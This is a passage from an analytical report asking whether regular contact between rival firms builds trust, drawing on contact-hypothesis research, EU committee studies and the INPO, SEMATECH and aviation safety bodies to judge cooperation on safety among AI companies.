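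*The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) applied a stricter standard, including only studies that assigned people at random and measured the results after a delay. Only 27 studies qualified. Nearly two-thirds of them appeared after the 2006 review, so only about ten could have been part of it. These studies still supported the conclusion that contact typically reduces prejudice, but the effects varied and were substantially weaker for ethnic or racial prejudice.

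Contact has a fairly strong record of reducing prejudice, but distrust between companies is a different problem. A prejudiced person has a mistaken or unfair view of a group, which meeting its members can correct. An AI lab that suspects a rival of planning to release a model early may be right. Contact would then confirm the suspicion or, worse, make the lab's delegate like her counterpart enough to stop asking questions.

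### Owners and players are free to act

None of the participants had to follow an employer's instructions. A restaurant owner in Nanchang who decided to trust another owner could send him a client immediately, so trust between the two people was almost the same as trust between their firms. The cricketers and footballers made decisions only for themselves.

The Nanchang results probably overstate what the same amount of contact would achieve between large companies, because a company's delegate may trust her counterpart as much as the Nanchang managers trusted theirs but have instructions to share nothing. None of the experiments asked people to keep a promise that went against their interests. Managers could share the tip with a competitor or stay silent, but they had not promised to share it.

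Instructions from a lab's leaders could also make its delegates more open than the managers in Nanchang were. Those managers had to decide for themselves whether to help a competitor, and many apparently decided not to. A delegate under orders to report every serious flaw to the other members would not have to make that choice each time.

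## Surveys and interviews with people who sit on joint committees

Like delegates from AI companies, and unlike the managers in Nanchang, officials on European Union committees answer to employers. Political scientists have asked many of these officials how years of meetings affected their views. Three such studies, published in 2005, later became chapters of a book that Checkel edited. The studies reach different conclusions about whether long service changes people, partly because they covered different bodies and different questions.

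### Years of service in the European Commission

The European Commission proposes EU laws and employs its own staff, who may not take instructions from any government. If any international body can change what its members believe, the Commission should be able to. Hooghe (2005) tested this in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* by surveying the Commission's most senior permanent officials. In 1996, 105 of 204 officials answered, and in 2002, 93 of 230 did.

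Her main measure was support for supranationalism, the view that EU institutions should take precedence over national governments in running the union. Officials rated two statements on this view from 1 to 7. Those who had served longer were slightly more supportive on average (a correlation of 0.16), but this alone does not show that working at the Commission increased their support.

Hooghe then controlled for other possible explanations, including each official's country, political leanings and years in a national ministry. With these controls, each additional year at the Commission was associated with a rise of only 0.014 points, a rate at which moving from neutral to mildly supportive would take 71 years. The rise was too small to distinguish from zero.

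Background mattered far more, and the best predictor was whether an official came from a federal country such as Germany or Belgium, where people grow up with several levels of government sharing power. Hooghe estimated that, with everything else at its average, an official from one of the least federal countries would score 3.8 and one from the most federal would score 5.7. Officials who had worked in a national ministry tended to be less supportive.

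The exception was the 78 officials who had joined before they were 30. Among them, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, so moving from neutral to mildly supportive would take about 13 years. Hooghe explains this by arguing that new experiences affect people most when they have few earlier ones to compare them with.

That may be right, but her survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they aged. More than half of those she interviewed in 1996 had left the Commission by September 2001. If sceptics who joined young tended to leave early, long-serving officials would look more supportive without anyone having changed their mind.

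Many AI researchers also start young, but this is only slightly encouraging for shared safety bodies. The young officials in Hooghe's survey worked for the Commission full time, whereas young researchers spend nearly all their formative years with their own lab's staff.

### Did supporters choose to join?

Averaged over thirteen policy areas, 65% of European Commission officials wanted decisions made at EU level, compared with 56% of national elites and 53% of the public. Recent recruits to the Commission also favoured EU decision-making more than either group did, which suggests that much of the difference existed before the Commission had much chance to influence them.

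Hooghe looked for selection in two ways. She asked officials why they had joined, and only about a quarter mentioned European integration as an ideal, while 39% mentioned building a career. She also checked whether Jacques Delors, a Commission president known for promoting people who shared his ambitions for Europe, had appointed unusually supportive officials. His appointees were somewhat more supportive than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

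These checks make deliberate selection look modest, but they can't rule it out. People may misremember why they took a job decades ago, and someone who joined for the career may still have liked the EU more than those who never applied. Hooghe acknowledges that a better test would compare successful applicants with rejected ones, and applicants with similar people who didn't apply.

### When the norm affects a career

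Hooghe also asked about the Commission's independence from national influence, a norm with more obvious personal consequences for officials. Governments had informal quotas of top jobs there, so national influence could help an official with good connections at home and deny a promotion to a better-qualified colleague of the wrong nationality.

In 1996, career incentives explained officials' views on this norm much better than socialisation did. For example, officials whose compatriots were well organised in Brussels, and could therefore help them get promoted, supported independence less. This pattern had largely disappeared by 2002, after allegations of fraud and nepotism brought down the Commission's leadership and new leaders changed the promotion rules.

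Support for supranationalism depended more on socialisation than on self-interest, probably because hardly anyone could work out how a more powerful EU would affect their own career. Hooghe concludes that socialisation has more influence on broad values, while self-interest has more influence when people can estimate what they stand to gain.

The same difference probably applies to AI delegates. If a survey found that they strongly agree that labs share a responsibility for safety, it would therefore be a poor guide to whether they would support delaying a particular model, which has much clearer drawbacks.

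### Meeting more often

Unlike Commission officials, who work for the EU, the national officials who negotiate in the Council of the EU still work for their governments, which makes them more like AI companies' delegates. In *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, Beyers studied officials from 89 of the Council's working groups, where civil servants discuss draft laws before more senior people see them.

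His design compared people with more and less exposure. One group consisted of Belgian part-timers, who worked mainly in ministries at home and attended occasionally. The others were full-timers from Belgium and other member states, many of whom worked in Brussels. The groups had spent similar numbers of years in such meetings, between nine and twelve on average, but the full-timers' contact was much more intense:

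| | Belgian part-timers | Belgian full-timers | Other full-timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent more than half of their working time on these meetings | 42% | 80% | 89% |
| Sat in a group that met more than once a month | 29% | 70% | 87% |

Officials rated nine statements about how they should act in the meetings. Some statements described a European role, such as developing a common policy, and others a national one, such as defending their country's position. Many of the theories Beyers was testing predicted that more intense contact would strengthen the European role.

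Extensive exposure to European meetings did not lead officials to adopt a more European role, and their experience at home seemed to matter more. Officials who were less involved in those meetings were the most likely to combine national and European roles.

Selection complicates this result too. Half of the Belgian full-timers and 72% of the part-timers said they became involved for reasons that had little to do with merit or interest, such as being available when nobody else wanted the job. If the full-timers were keener on Europe from the start, they should have looked more European even without socialisation, which makes the null result more striking.

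But the Belgian full-timers were also more likely to have worked for a minister or a political party. A government may send the people it trusts most to its most important negotiations, and these people may be unusually hard to win over. If so, selection could hide a real effect of contact. AI companies might likewise send a loyal executive to their most important forum and a curious researcher to a minor working group. The researcher would then seem more cooperative even if the executive's forum had done more to change its members' minds.

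Beyers raised another possibility that has little to do with contact. When a government's instructions are vague, its official has more room to pursue a common solution and may come to see that as the job. A lab's delegate might likewise seem committed to the group because her company hasn't yet told her what to defend, and that could change quickly once a proposal threatens a launch.

### Inside the ambassadors' committee

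The strongest evidence that a committee can change its members comes from a more senior body, the Committee of Permanent Representatives (COREPER). The member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies meet there every week, in separate groups, to prepare decisions for government ministers. *The Janus Face of Brussels* (Lewis, 2005) is based on 118 interviews held between 1996 and 2003, 31 of them with ambassadors and deputies and most of the rest with their advisers and other officials.

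Members stay for about five years on average, and some for more than ten. They work on nearly every subject the EU deals with, so someone who gives way on fishing this week may need help on the environment next week. The ambassadors discuss the hardest problems over lunch, without note-takers or translators. Experts from the national capitals can't attend the committee's meetings, and one official called those experts "spies".

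Lewis identified five unwritten rules:

- Members return favours over the long run without keeping exact accounts.
- They speak frankly and trust each other to keep confidences.
- They try to understand each other's problems at home.
- They look for consensus even when a majority could win a vote.
- They are willing to compromise, and they drop a demand when they can't convince the others that it is justified.

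Newcomers take time to learn these rules. One deputy remembered seeing his colleagues as opponents at first, and others found that reading out their instructions achieved nothing. In COREPER, Lewis saw some of what Johnston calls mimicking, whereas Hooghe's interviews suggested that newcomers to the Commission preferred to wait and see how things worked.

People can follow the rules without becoming less loyal to their country. The members Lewis interviewed described having two jobs, representing their government and making sure the committee reached agreement, and mostly didn't feel they had to choose between them. He concludes that they had added a European identity to their national one. Their employers were sometimes less comfortable with the two roles. A German ambassador joked that people at home called him the *ständiger Verräter*, or permanent traitor, a pun on his title, *ständiger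 Vertreter*, or permanent representative.

The employers had some reason for suspicion, because members sometimes worked together to change each other's instructions. An ambassador with an impossible demand from his capital could ask the others to oppose it fiercely, then report the opposition home and request something more realistic. Delegates from AI labs could use the same trick to make their own companies more cautious. But a chief executive who found out might trust the forum's next warning less, even if it was real.

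### A negotiation over voting rights

To see whether the unwritten rules affected decisions, Lewis reconstructed the negotiation of a 1994 law that let EU citizens vote and stand in local elections wherever they lived in the union. Most member states had to change their constitutions to comply, and polls at the time found no area where the public opposed EU action more. The law needed unanimous support, so any member state could have blocked it.

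Several governments wanted exceptions. Luxembourg got one quite easily because citizens of other EU countries made up about 30% of its electorate. The others had to persuade the ambassadors that their problems were equally serious. Lewis reports that nobody threatened a veto, and he finds this hard to explain if the ambassadors were only bargaining. His account is also consistent with less flattering explanations, which the last column lists.

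| Delegation | What happened | Lewis's interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Wanted foreign voters to have lived there for three years, but dropped the demand when it failed to convince the others | Role playing | The demand was not worth a fight |
| Austria | Asked twice for an exception and got a sharp refusal from the German chairman | The group shamed a newcomer that did not yet know its role | Austria joined the EU only in January 1995, after the law's adoption, so it presumably had no vote |
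| Portugal | Opposed most exceptions but abstained | Calculation, together with respect for the group's rules | Portugal wanted goodwill for later negotiations |
| Belgium | Won a limited exception for areas where foreign voters could change the balance between language groups | Its argument persuaded the others | Its ambassador said that the Flemish parliament would reject the law otherwise, which was close to a veto threat |
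| France | Dropped a proposed 20% cap on foreigners' council seats in some towns and accepted Belgium's exception | Normative suasion | France had already won an exception for local posts with a part in electing its Senate |

The French case matters most for AI companies because the delegate changed his mind and his employer followed. According to Lewis, the ambassador came to believe that the cap was unjustified and that Belgium deserved its exception. He then used his seniority to convince his foreign minister, although the French Senate was sensitive about foreigners' voting rights. In the earlier example of the lab researcher, the chief executive does not follow and releases a model anyway.

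The case is good evidence that this can happen, but one ambassador can't show how often it does. Lewis conducted his interviews at least a year after the negotiation, and some more than eight years after. Diplomats may prefer to remember that a good argument persuaded them, rather than that they made a trade. Lewis compared several participants' accounts, which reduces the risk that one person invented the story, but the participants could all share a flattering memory of their committee.

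The circumstances also favoured agreement. The treaty set a deadline of 31 December 1994, and many governments had told their ambassadors to settle the matter privately because they feared a public row. A lab that had just finished a profitable model might instead tell its delegate not to compromise.

### Why the results differ

Lewis tried to limit selection bias by asking members about their first meetings, including newcomers from both old and new member states, and interviewing some people again later. This helps to show that people from different countries changed in similar ways after they arrived, but without a comparison group he couldn't tell how they would have changed in another diplomatic post. Hooghe and Beyers could compare people with more and less exposure, but neither had a record of what those people believed before they joined.

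The results conflict less than they seem to, because each study measured something different. Hooghe asked who should govern Europe, Beyers asked officials what their role should be, and Lewis mainly studied how people treated each other in a negotiation. An ambassador can keep the same views on European government for his whole career and still think it wrong to block a reasonable request from Belgium. A change only in how negotiators treat each other might be enough for AI companies to keep their promises to one another. A delegate can still want her company to win, as long as she and her employer both refuse to win by breaking an agreement.

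The bodies differ too. Lewis attributes COREPER's effect to the number of subjects it handles and its protection from domestic politics, rather than to the amount of contact alone. Its members also have real influence over the outcome. Only ministers can formally decide, but they usually approve what the ambassadors have agreed without reopening the discussion.

Existing AI bodies have much narrower agendas, and most of their delegates can't set release dates. A narrow agenda gives members fewer concessions to trade, so a lab that makes one on testing may wait a long time for anything in return. Adding subjects could help, but rival firms that traded concessions across their whole businesses would look a lot like a cartel.

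Lewis draws on work by David Stasavage, who argued that when supporters can watch negotiators, the negotiators have a reason to take unyielding positions to show how hard they are fighting. Closed meetings remove that reason, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether the members have agreed to something useful. A safety body might keep most of the benefit by holding closed discussions and publishing the resulting commitments.

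The change Lewis describes was partial and could be reversed. He found that British representatives followed the unwritten rules selectively in areas such as social policy, where they objected to EU policy on principle. He also expected members to return to calculation if the committee lost its broad agenda or its privacy. So even in the most favourable of the three cases, the norm was weaker where a member's employer cared most.

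### What to ask AI delegates

The employees' letter of July 2026 can't replace a survey of this kind. Only people who agreed with the letter signed it, so it can't show how common their views were. It also concerned the pressure on companies rather than how meetings with rivals had affected anyone's trust.

A useful survey would start before a delegate's first meeting and include colleagues with similar jobs who never attend. It would follow delegates after they leave, since a survey of current members misses anyone who quit in frustration. Researchers could adapt Beyers's nine statements quite easily, perhaps by asking delegates to rate how far they should defend their lab's position and how far they should look for a rule every lab can follow.

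Questions about trust should separate trust in the counterpart from trust in her company, as Zaheer and colleagues do. Researchers could ask a delegate whether she expects her counterpart to report a serious flaw honestly, and then whether she expects the other lab to report it if someone else takes the counterpart's place.

The survey should also ask delegates whether they would support a six-week delay if it meant their own lab lost its lead, because Hooghe's results suggest that people answer differently when they can see how a norm would affect their careers. Their answers still wouldn't prove that they would act that way. Asking the executives who control releases the same question, without telling them what their delegates had said, would at least show whether the people who must keep the promises agree with the delegates who make them.

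## Case histories from nuclear power, computer chips and aviation

In the US nuclear industry, the executives who must keep the promises attend the meetings themselves. Once a year, usually in November, the chief executives of the companies that run the plants meet privately to hear every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting.

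The grades come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the companies set up to police their own plants. Two other American bodies have brought rival firms together for many years: SEMATECH, a research consortium of computer chip makers, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which uses pooled airline data. All three have a reputation for success, but only INPO has much of a record of getting members to give up money for safety.

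### How nuclear plants inspect each other

Utilities created INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had just told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities also had a direct interest in each other's conduct, as the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests. According to Wallace's *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), the industry cancelled 100 planned plants after the accident. A second accident could have threatened the plants already running.

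The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. INPO then passed useful lessons to the other plants without naming the site, and checked whether weak plants were fixing their problems.

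The reviews involved the same companies over time but different people. By 2010 some 13,000 experts had taken part, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Plant managers could not rely on knowing the inspectors, so they had to trust INPO's procedures and the other utilities in general. This is closer to trust between organisations than between individuals.

About 40% of plants received a 1, another 40% to 50% received a 2, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner during the same conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One former executive compared the recognition to winning an Academy Award.

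The private meeting is a good example of what Johnston calls social influence. The executives heard about every poor grade, and they presumably cared what the heads of other nuclear companies thought of them. The meeting also avoided the problem of a sincere delegate who can't bind her firm, because the executives hearing the criticism could order the repairs.

### The insurer and the regulator

Poor grades from INPO could mean higher insurance premiums as well as embarrassment. The plants' owners insure each other through a jointly owned company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reviews INPO's grades at least once a year and charges the best plants less. It also requires owners either to be active members of INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight. When the oil spill commission reported, no owner had ever left INPO, and the insurer's board would quickly have discussed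 cancelling the cover of one that did, so membership was voluntary largely in name.

A higher insurance premium has the features that made punishment work in laboratory experiments. It affects only the badly run plant, and no single rival imposes it, so the plant's owner has nobody obvious to take revenge on.

INPO could also turn to the government. It met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC had the legal power to close a plant.

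From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees sleeping at work. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in March 1987. INPO then helped to force out the leaders of its owner, Philadelphia Electric, in 1988. The oil spill commission treats this as the moment when INPO earned its standing in the industry. But peer pressure had failed for more than two years, and INPO helped to remove the executives only after the regulator had closed the plant.

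Wallace recalled that some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and that senior executives responded by reviewing the institute and giving it more power. He had been a senior executive at a utility, so he may remember the outcome fondly, but his account suggests that goodwill after the accident was not enough to make every member accept INPO's authority.

### What the utilities gave up

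Jim Ellis, INPO's chief executive, told the oil spill commission in 2010 that during its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems. A delayed start-up is the closest equivalent in these three cases to an AI company holding back a finished model, because the plant earns nothing during the delay.

However, waiting carried less risk for a utility than it does for an AI company. In the 1980s most utilities had no competitors in the areas they supplied. A Pennsylvania utility that closed its reactor for six months had to buy or generate replacement power, which was expensive, but a utility in California could not take its customers in the meantime.

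Much of what INPO asked for was also in the plants' commercial interest, at least over several years. An emergency shutdown costs about $10 million even in a simple case, according to an INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A company that follows advice in its own commercial interest has not made a costly commitment, though it may have needed its peers to convince it that the advice was good.

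In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. These figures come from INPO's own chief executive, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience.

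The absence of another major accident is hard to interpret. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years without one before Three Mile Island, and they ran for roughly 3,000 more by 2010. If the risk had stayed at one accident in 400 reactor-years, the country should have had seven or eight more. But a single accident is a poor basis for estimating the earlier risk, which may have been much lower than that.

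### When nuclear companies began to compete

From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that depended on those markets for their revenue. Some people feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing reactors that changed hands with reactors that didn't. She found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

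*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby, NEI, similarly describes 20 years of steady improvement and attributes it to many causes, including a strong independent regulator. INPO evidently survived the arrival of competition. Camacho reported that every US utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to it in April 2026.

This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test of cooperation between rivals. All the plants sell the same product, and a plant that learns how another maintains its pumps gains little at the other's expense. The new owners also earned more when their reactors ran without interruption, so competition gave them another reason to follow much of INPO's advice. An AI company has no comparable way to profit from delaying a model.

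INPO now faces a harder test with start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor. Of nine companies in a US government pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. The government wanted the pilot reactors to sustain a nuclear reaction by 4 July. An adviser to one of the companies said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it wasn't yet clear how the regulator would oversee small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said firms trying to make money will question anything that doesn't directly contribute to their profits.

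These start-ups resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do, since they have investors to satisfy and are racing to be first. But they also differ from the utilities in ways that have little to do with competition. Most have never run a reactor, so they have no operating plant to insure and have never seen INPO's advice save them money. Some may join later, and insurers may press them to do so once their reactors are running. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven other companies outside its supplier programme.

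The regulator is planning fewer inspections, and its chair has partly justified this by citing the industry's own strong safety culture. INPO's past success may therefore have helped to justify the cuts, which could weaken that culture if it depended on the threat of a strict regulator.

### SEMATECH finds an easier task

Computer chip makers compete much more directly than the old utilities did. In 1987, 14 leading US producers founded SEMATECH to develop better ways of making chips. They were losing ground to Japanese producers, and the Defense Department did not want to depend on foreign chips. The federal government contributed $100 million a year. William Spencer, a former head of the consortium, wrote in a National Academies report that its initial budget was about $200 million and that its members made up about 75% of the US industry.

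The founders originally hoped to develop manufacturing methods together. But a chip maker's methods were among its most valuable secrets, so members were reluctant to reveal their best ones. Members also lent the consortium many of its engineers, who worked beside engineers from competing companies but expected to return to their own.

Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995), in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, studied the consortium by observing it, interviewing people and reading its records. They describe early disorder and uncertainty about what it should do, followed by the growth of a "moral community" in which people and firms contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate and specific return. IBM and AT&T, for example, each contributed chip technology for the consortium to work on. As cooperation grew, new norms and working practices gave it more structure.

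This resembles the strong form of socialisation, and it occurred among real competitors. But the study followed one consortium and had no comparison group, so it can't show what similar engineers would have done elsewhere. People who worked hard on a joint project may also remember it as more generous than it was.

The members also knew each other already. *The Semiconductor Industry*, a paper on cooperation between industry, universities and government, reports that they had formed the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977 and, through it, a body to fund university research in 1982. The opening chapter of Browning and Shetler's book *Sematech* (2000) is called "Long-Established Relations Drive Cooperation". If the title is right, SEMATECH inherited some of the trust it later became famous for. A new AI body whose members lack a similar history should not expect the same results from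 its first three years of meetings.

The consortium also shifted more of its effort from the members' own manufacturing methods to improving the machines and materials they all bought from American suppliers. Members could now describe a fault in a supplier's machine without explaining how they made their best chips. The managers in Nanchang were likewise more open about things that couldn't help a rival's firm.

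It is therefore difficult to tell how much of the later cooperation came from trust and how much from choosing a problem that required less of it. AI companies could also choose such a problem, by developing testing tools together or improving the security of shared suppliers. This would probably be useful, but success would be little evidence of whether they would delay a model for each other.

LSI Logic and Micron left the consortium in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. Nonmembers could also buy the better machines, so a firm that left could keep some of the benefit without paying for the research. It faced no threat comparable to the loss of insurance that a utility outside INPO risked. The departures also make it harder to show that contact made the remaining members more cooperative, because the least satisfied firms had already gone.

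Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, come closest to testing whether members made a sacrifice. They compared members' research spending with that of other US chip firms. If SEMATECH committed its members to research that would also benefit others, they should have spent more in total. If it mainly helped them avoid duplicating research, they should have spent less. They found that members spent about $300 million a year less. SEMATECH seems to have been valuable to its members partly because it saved them money, so their lower spending is not evidence of a sacrifice.

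Cooperation did not depend entirely on the subsidy, and firms that had joined to resist foreign competition found other reasons to stay. Fitch's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control* describes the consortium in its ninth year as becoming less dependent on government money and seeking partners in Europe and Japan. According to the National Academies, it later became International SEMATECH and continued to attract growing investment from its industrial members.

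The foreign threat helped SEMATECH because the consortium's purpose was to make American firms more competitive. In AI, the same kind of threat could undermine a safety agreement. If US companies agreed to slow down, fear of being overtaken by a Chinese company would give them a reason to break the agreement.

### Sharing airline data through a third party

Airlines compete for passengers, but a crash can make people afraid to fly with any of them. In 1996, the crashes of a ValuJet flight and a TWA flight killed 340 people in the United States. A White House commission then called for the fatal accident rate to fall by 80% in ten years. The industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates it, formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 and adopted that goal.

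The team studied past crashes and recommended voluntary changes. As crashes became rarer, it had fewer to learn from, so in 2007 the FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme to look for danger in ordinary flights.

The data come from several sources, including aircraft recorders and pilots' reports of their own mistakes. Pilots can report without fear of reprisal, and a committee reviews each report and can recommend a remedy, according to AIN's *FAA-Industry Safety Program Needs Work, DOT Says* (2009). The airline then removes information that identifies the crew or the company before sending the data to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

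MITRE combines the data and looks for patterns. A board that includes airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies approves each study. If a study reveals a problem, the safety team decides whether the industry or the government should act. An airline can compare its own record with the average, but it can't see another airline's data. Under the programme's published principles, nobody may use the information to punish a participant.

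Airlines in this arrangement need to trust the rules and MITRE, which has no commercial interest in the data, but they don't have to trust their competitors with anything very sensitive. MITRE recalls having to show participants that it could protect their data and keep it anonymous. An AI safety body could copy this arrangement for reports of flaws and accidents, and might get candid reports long before its members trusted each other.

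The rules even keep the data from government inspectors. In a survey for the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), 74% of FAA inspectors and analysts who knew about the programme thought access to national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. They still did not have that access when the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) looked again. An FAA official told The Washington Times (2013) that airlines would not hand over the information without secrecy. He may well have been right, but the secrecy means that the people who can punish an airline learn less from the programme than they could.

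Membership grew quickly. The auditors counted 11 airlines at the start and 44 in 2013, although only six of the original 11 remained, partly because of mergers. By September 2020 the programme covered 99% of airline operations. Contributions lagged behind membership. In 2013 the members accounted for 95% of operations, but recorder data covered only about 41%. Much of this gap had technical causes, such as older aircraft without suitable equipment, so it doesn't measure cheating, but it is a reason not to judge a sharing scheme by the number of firms that join.

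### How much safer did it make flying?

The safety team reported in 2007 that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%, slightly more than its goal. The data programme didn't begin until that autumn, so it can't have caused the fall, although accounts of the programme's success often mention the two together.

The team may deserve some of the credit, but flying had been getting safer for decades. According to the oil spill commission, the United States had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell by more than 95% before the team existed, an average drop of roughly 60% to 70% every ten years. This is only a rough comparison, because the earliest improvements were probably the easiest and not all major accidents are fatal. The team also set its goal just after an unusually bad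 year, so some improvement was likely in any case.

Individual changes are better evidence of the programme's influence than the overall rate. By 2017 the safety team had adopted 22 measures based on the shared data, according to NBAA, a trade association for business aviation. In Denver, an analysis of the programme's data on the risk of collisions between arriving aircraft led directly to a new approach path for one runway in 2022, though it isn't possible to count the accidents this prevented.

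The collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 showed a serious weakness in ASIAS. An Army helicopter hit an airliner that was about to land, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, set out the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which she chairs. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. ASIAS had access to data on how close the aircraft came to each other, but nobody there was actively monitoring it. The Army did not take part in ASIAS.

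More data might not have been enough. After a near-collision in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, and they made further proposals in later years. Managers higher up in the FAA did not adopt these proposals. As in the invented case of the AI safety researcher, the people who could act did not follow the shared advice of those who understood the danger.

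Many helicopter operators also didn't know they had been involved in close calls. One changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The investigators blamed the lack of a process for notifying operators, not the rules on anonymity. But any scheme that hides who was involved needs a separate way to tell the people who can fix the problem.

### Features that occur together

The table compares the three cases.

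| | INPO | SEMATECH | Aviation team and data programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between members | Low while utilities served separate areas, higher after markets opened | High in selling chips, lower in dealing with suppliers | High in selling tickets, low on safety |
| Frequency of contact | Yearly meeting of chief executives, inspections every two years, staff on loan throughout | Daily for the engineers on loan | Continuing exchange of data, with meetings to discuss safety problems |
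| Turnover | Stable companies, rotating inspectors | Rotating engineers, and three of 14 companies gone by 1993 | Many new airlines, and six of 11 original members left in 2013 |
| Outside threat | An accident anywhere could hurt every plant | Japanese chip makers | A crash could frighten every airline's passengers |
| Sanctions | Poor grades, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance, a report to the regulator | Loss of access to joint research | No punishment for what the shared data reveal |
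| Government role | A regulator that could close plants | Nearly half of the early budget | A regulator that helps run the programme but agrees not to use its data for punishment |
| Evidence of costly commitment | Moderate: some companies shut plants or delayed start-ups | Weak: members lent staff but saved on research | Weak: airlines share anonymous data and adopt voluntary measures |

All three bodies involved regular contact between rivals, an outside threat and a strong government role, so none of them shows what contact achieves on its own. A utility executive who had met his peers every year for a decade might have felt an obligation to them. But he would also have feared another Three Mile Island, the regulator and a higher insurance bill, and any of these fears could have led him to behave the same way.

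The features that vary between the cases are also hard to separate. INPO has the best evidence of costly commitments, but it also had the least rivalry between members and the strongest sanctions. Either might have been enough to make the utilities comply. Separating their effects would require a body with strong sanctions and intense rivalry, or one with neither.

The reactor start-ups don't solve this problem, because they face both more competition and less pressure from insurers than the old utilities. If they stay out of INPO, either difference could be the reason.

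Copying only part of INPO's model is therefore risky. AI companies could easily adopt its peer reviews and annual meeting of chief executives. But without an insurer that reads the grades and a regulator that can act on them, they might repeat what happened at Peach Bottom between 1984 and 1987, when the plant kept running even though inspectors repeatedly reported problems. When oil companies were considering the model in 2010, even Marvin Fertel, then head of the nuclear lobby, conceded that competitive issues vary among industries, though he said that some components must be transferable, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

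### The schemes that failed

People study these three bodies because they lasted and because many people think they worked. US firms had registered more than 575 research consortia by the end of 1995, according to Ham, Linden and Appleyard's *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*. SEMATECH is one of the few that outsiders still discuss. If most of the others also had regular meetings and staff on loan, those features can't explain why SEMATECH did well. Much of the praise also comes from people who ran the successful bodies or worked closely with them. Statistics that cover a whole industry, such as those on the chemical makers' safety programme, are less prone to this bias because they include the firms that cheated or never joined.

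The chapter in which the oil spill commission praised INPO also describes several failures. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil companies while lobbying to protect them from expensive rules. Its members had plenty of contact and expertise, but industry officials told the commission that its standards had increasingly become ones that almost every company could already meet. INPO's leaders, by contrast, say that it may not act as an advocate for the nuclear industry. From 2004, a voluntary US programme let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008.

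In offshore drilling, the rate of deaths per hour worked from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Working conditions and differences in how countries record deaths may explain some of the gap, but the commission thought it reflected different safety cultures and systems of regulation. If so, a company's conduct depends a good deal on where it operates, and how seriously its managers take safety in one place is a poor guide to what they will do in another.

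The most direct contrast with INPO is how electric utilities handled coal ash, a toxic waste they also produce. They persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary storage plan, which was much weaker than INPO's scheme. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which had stored its ash under the voluntary plan but also ran nuclear plants and, as a member of INPO, accepted intrusive inspections of its reactors.

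## Statistics on membership, exit and cheating

The Tennessee Valley Authority is only one company, so its managers could explain much of the difference between its records on reactors and coal ash. The US chemical industry allows a much larger comparison, because most firms stayed out of its main safety programme and the government required both members and non-members to report toxic releases from their larger plants.

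### Thousands of meetings and no penalties

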